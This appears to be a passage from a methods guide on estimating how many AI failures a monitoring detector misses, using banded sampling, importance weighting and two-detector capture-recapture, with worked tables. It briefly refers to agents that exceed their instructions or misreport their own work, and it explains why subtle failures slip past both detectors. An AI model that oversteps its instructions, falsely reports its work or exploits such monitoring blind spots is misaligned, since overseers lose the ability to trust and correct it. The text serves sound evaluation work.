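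Testers can read fewer records by sampling more heavily where they expect misses, usually just below the detector's threshold. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) recommends this for online platforms that must report how much prohibited content they miss. The tester sorts records into bands by score, labels a random sample from each band, and multiplies the share of misses in each sample by the number of records in its band. Poor scores make the estimate less precise but don't bias it, as long as people label the records correctly.

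Suppose reviewers have confirmed 100 of the 200 flags among 10,000 sessions, and the tester reads 400 sessions from each of two unflagged bands:

| Band | Sessions | Read | Misses found | Estimated misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 800 | 400 | 10 | 20 |
| Low scores | 9,000 | 400 | 0 | 0 |

The estimated recall is 100/120, or 83%. But finding no failures in 400 low-scoring sessions is compatible with a failure rate of 0.75% among them, which would mean about 67 more misses and a recall of 53%. Most of the uncertainty comes from the low-scoring sessions, which would also contain any kind of failure that the detector doesn't recognise. Reading only the sessions near the threshold would miss all of those failures.

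*The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) used this method to check a program that classifies changes to detection rules. The sample had 60 changes that the program had flagged and 15 from each of four groups that it hadn't. The person labelling the changes saw them in random order, without the explanations that had accompanied them. With only 15 items from a group, the miss rate there could still be 18% even if none of them is a miss, and in a large group those misses could outnumber everything the program caught.

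Testers can also give each record its own chance of selection instead of using bands. A miss that had a 1 in 50 chance of selection then counts as 50 misses. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) points out that sampling only the records the detector got wrong would be ideal, but testers can't identify those records without the labels. The paper therefore combines bands with unequal chances of selection inside each band, which protects the estimate if the scores are misleading.

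Lim and Neo (2026) used a related approach in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* to check judges that look for agents exceeding their instructions. The judges mark close decisions as "tough calls", which identifies borderline cases even without a numerical score. Lim and Neo checked flagged, unflagged and borderline transcripts by hand and weighted the results to represent the full set. They checked only ten transcripts per judge, so this could reveal only large errors. The transcripts began as real sessions but continued with a simulated user, so they weren't fully natural.

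### Comparing two detectors

A second detector can give an estimate of recall without anyone reading unflagged records. Suppose reviewers confirm 100 failures flagged by detector A and 80 flagged by detector B, and 60 of these are the same. A caught 60 of B's 80, so its estimated recall is 75%, and the estimated total is

total ≈ 100 × 80 / 60 = 133

Together, the two detectors found 120 different failures, which leaves about 13 that both missed. *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting* (2025) describes the same method for combining records of disease. The method resembles error seeding, except that the naturally occurring failures that B found take the place of planted bugs.

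The calculation assumes that the detectors catch failures independently, so that A is as likely to catch a failure that B missed as one that B caught. *Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026), which applies such methods to deaths in Gaza, lists three further assumptions for the simplest version: the population does not change between the two searches, every member has the same chance of being found, and records are matched correctly.

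Equal chances are very unlikely for AI failures, since some are much easier to detect than others. Suppose there are 100 plain failures and 100 subtle ones. Each detector catches 90% of the plain ones and 10% of the subtle ones, and within each group their misses are independent:

| | Plain | Subtle | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Caught by A | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Caught by B | 90 | 10 | 100 |
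| Caught by both | 81 | 1 | 82 |

The formula estimates 122 failures when there are 200. It gives A a recall of 82%, though A caught only half the failures. Together the detectors found 118 failures, so the tester would conclude that about four remained when there were actually 82. Finding the same obvious cases twice makes the detectors look better than they are, as selection bias does in collections of natural failures.

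Using detectors that rely on different evidence should reduce this error. Developers' complaints could provide a second list. Transluce and Tang et al. both searched *SWE-chat* sessions for agents that misreported their own work. A tester could take the cases where a developer complained about a false report and count how many the judge had flagged for overselling. The result would probably still overstate the judge's recall, because blatant false claims are easier for both the developer and the judge to notice, and false reports that both missed would not be counted.
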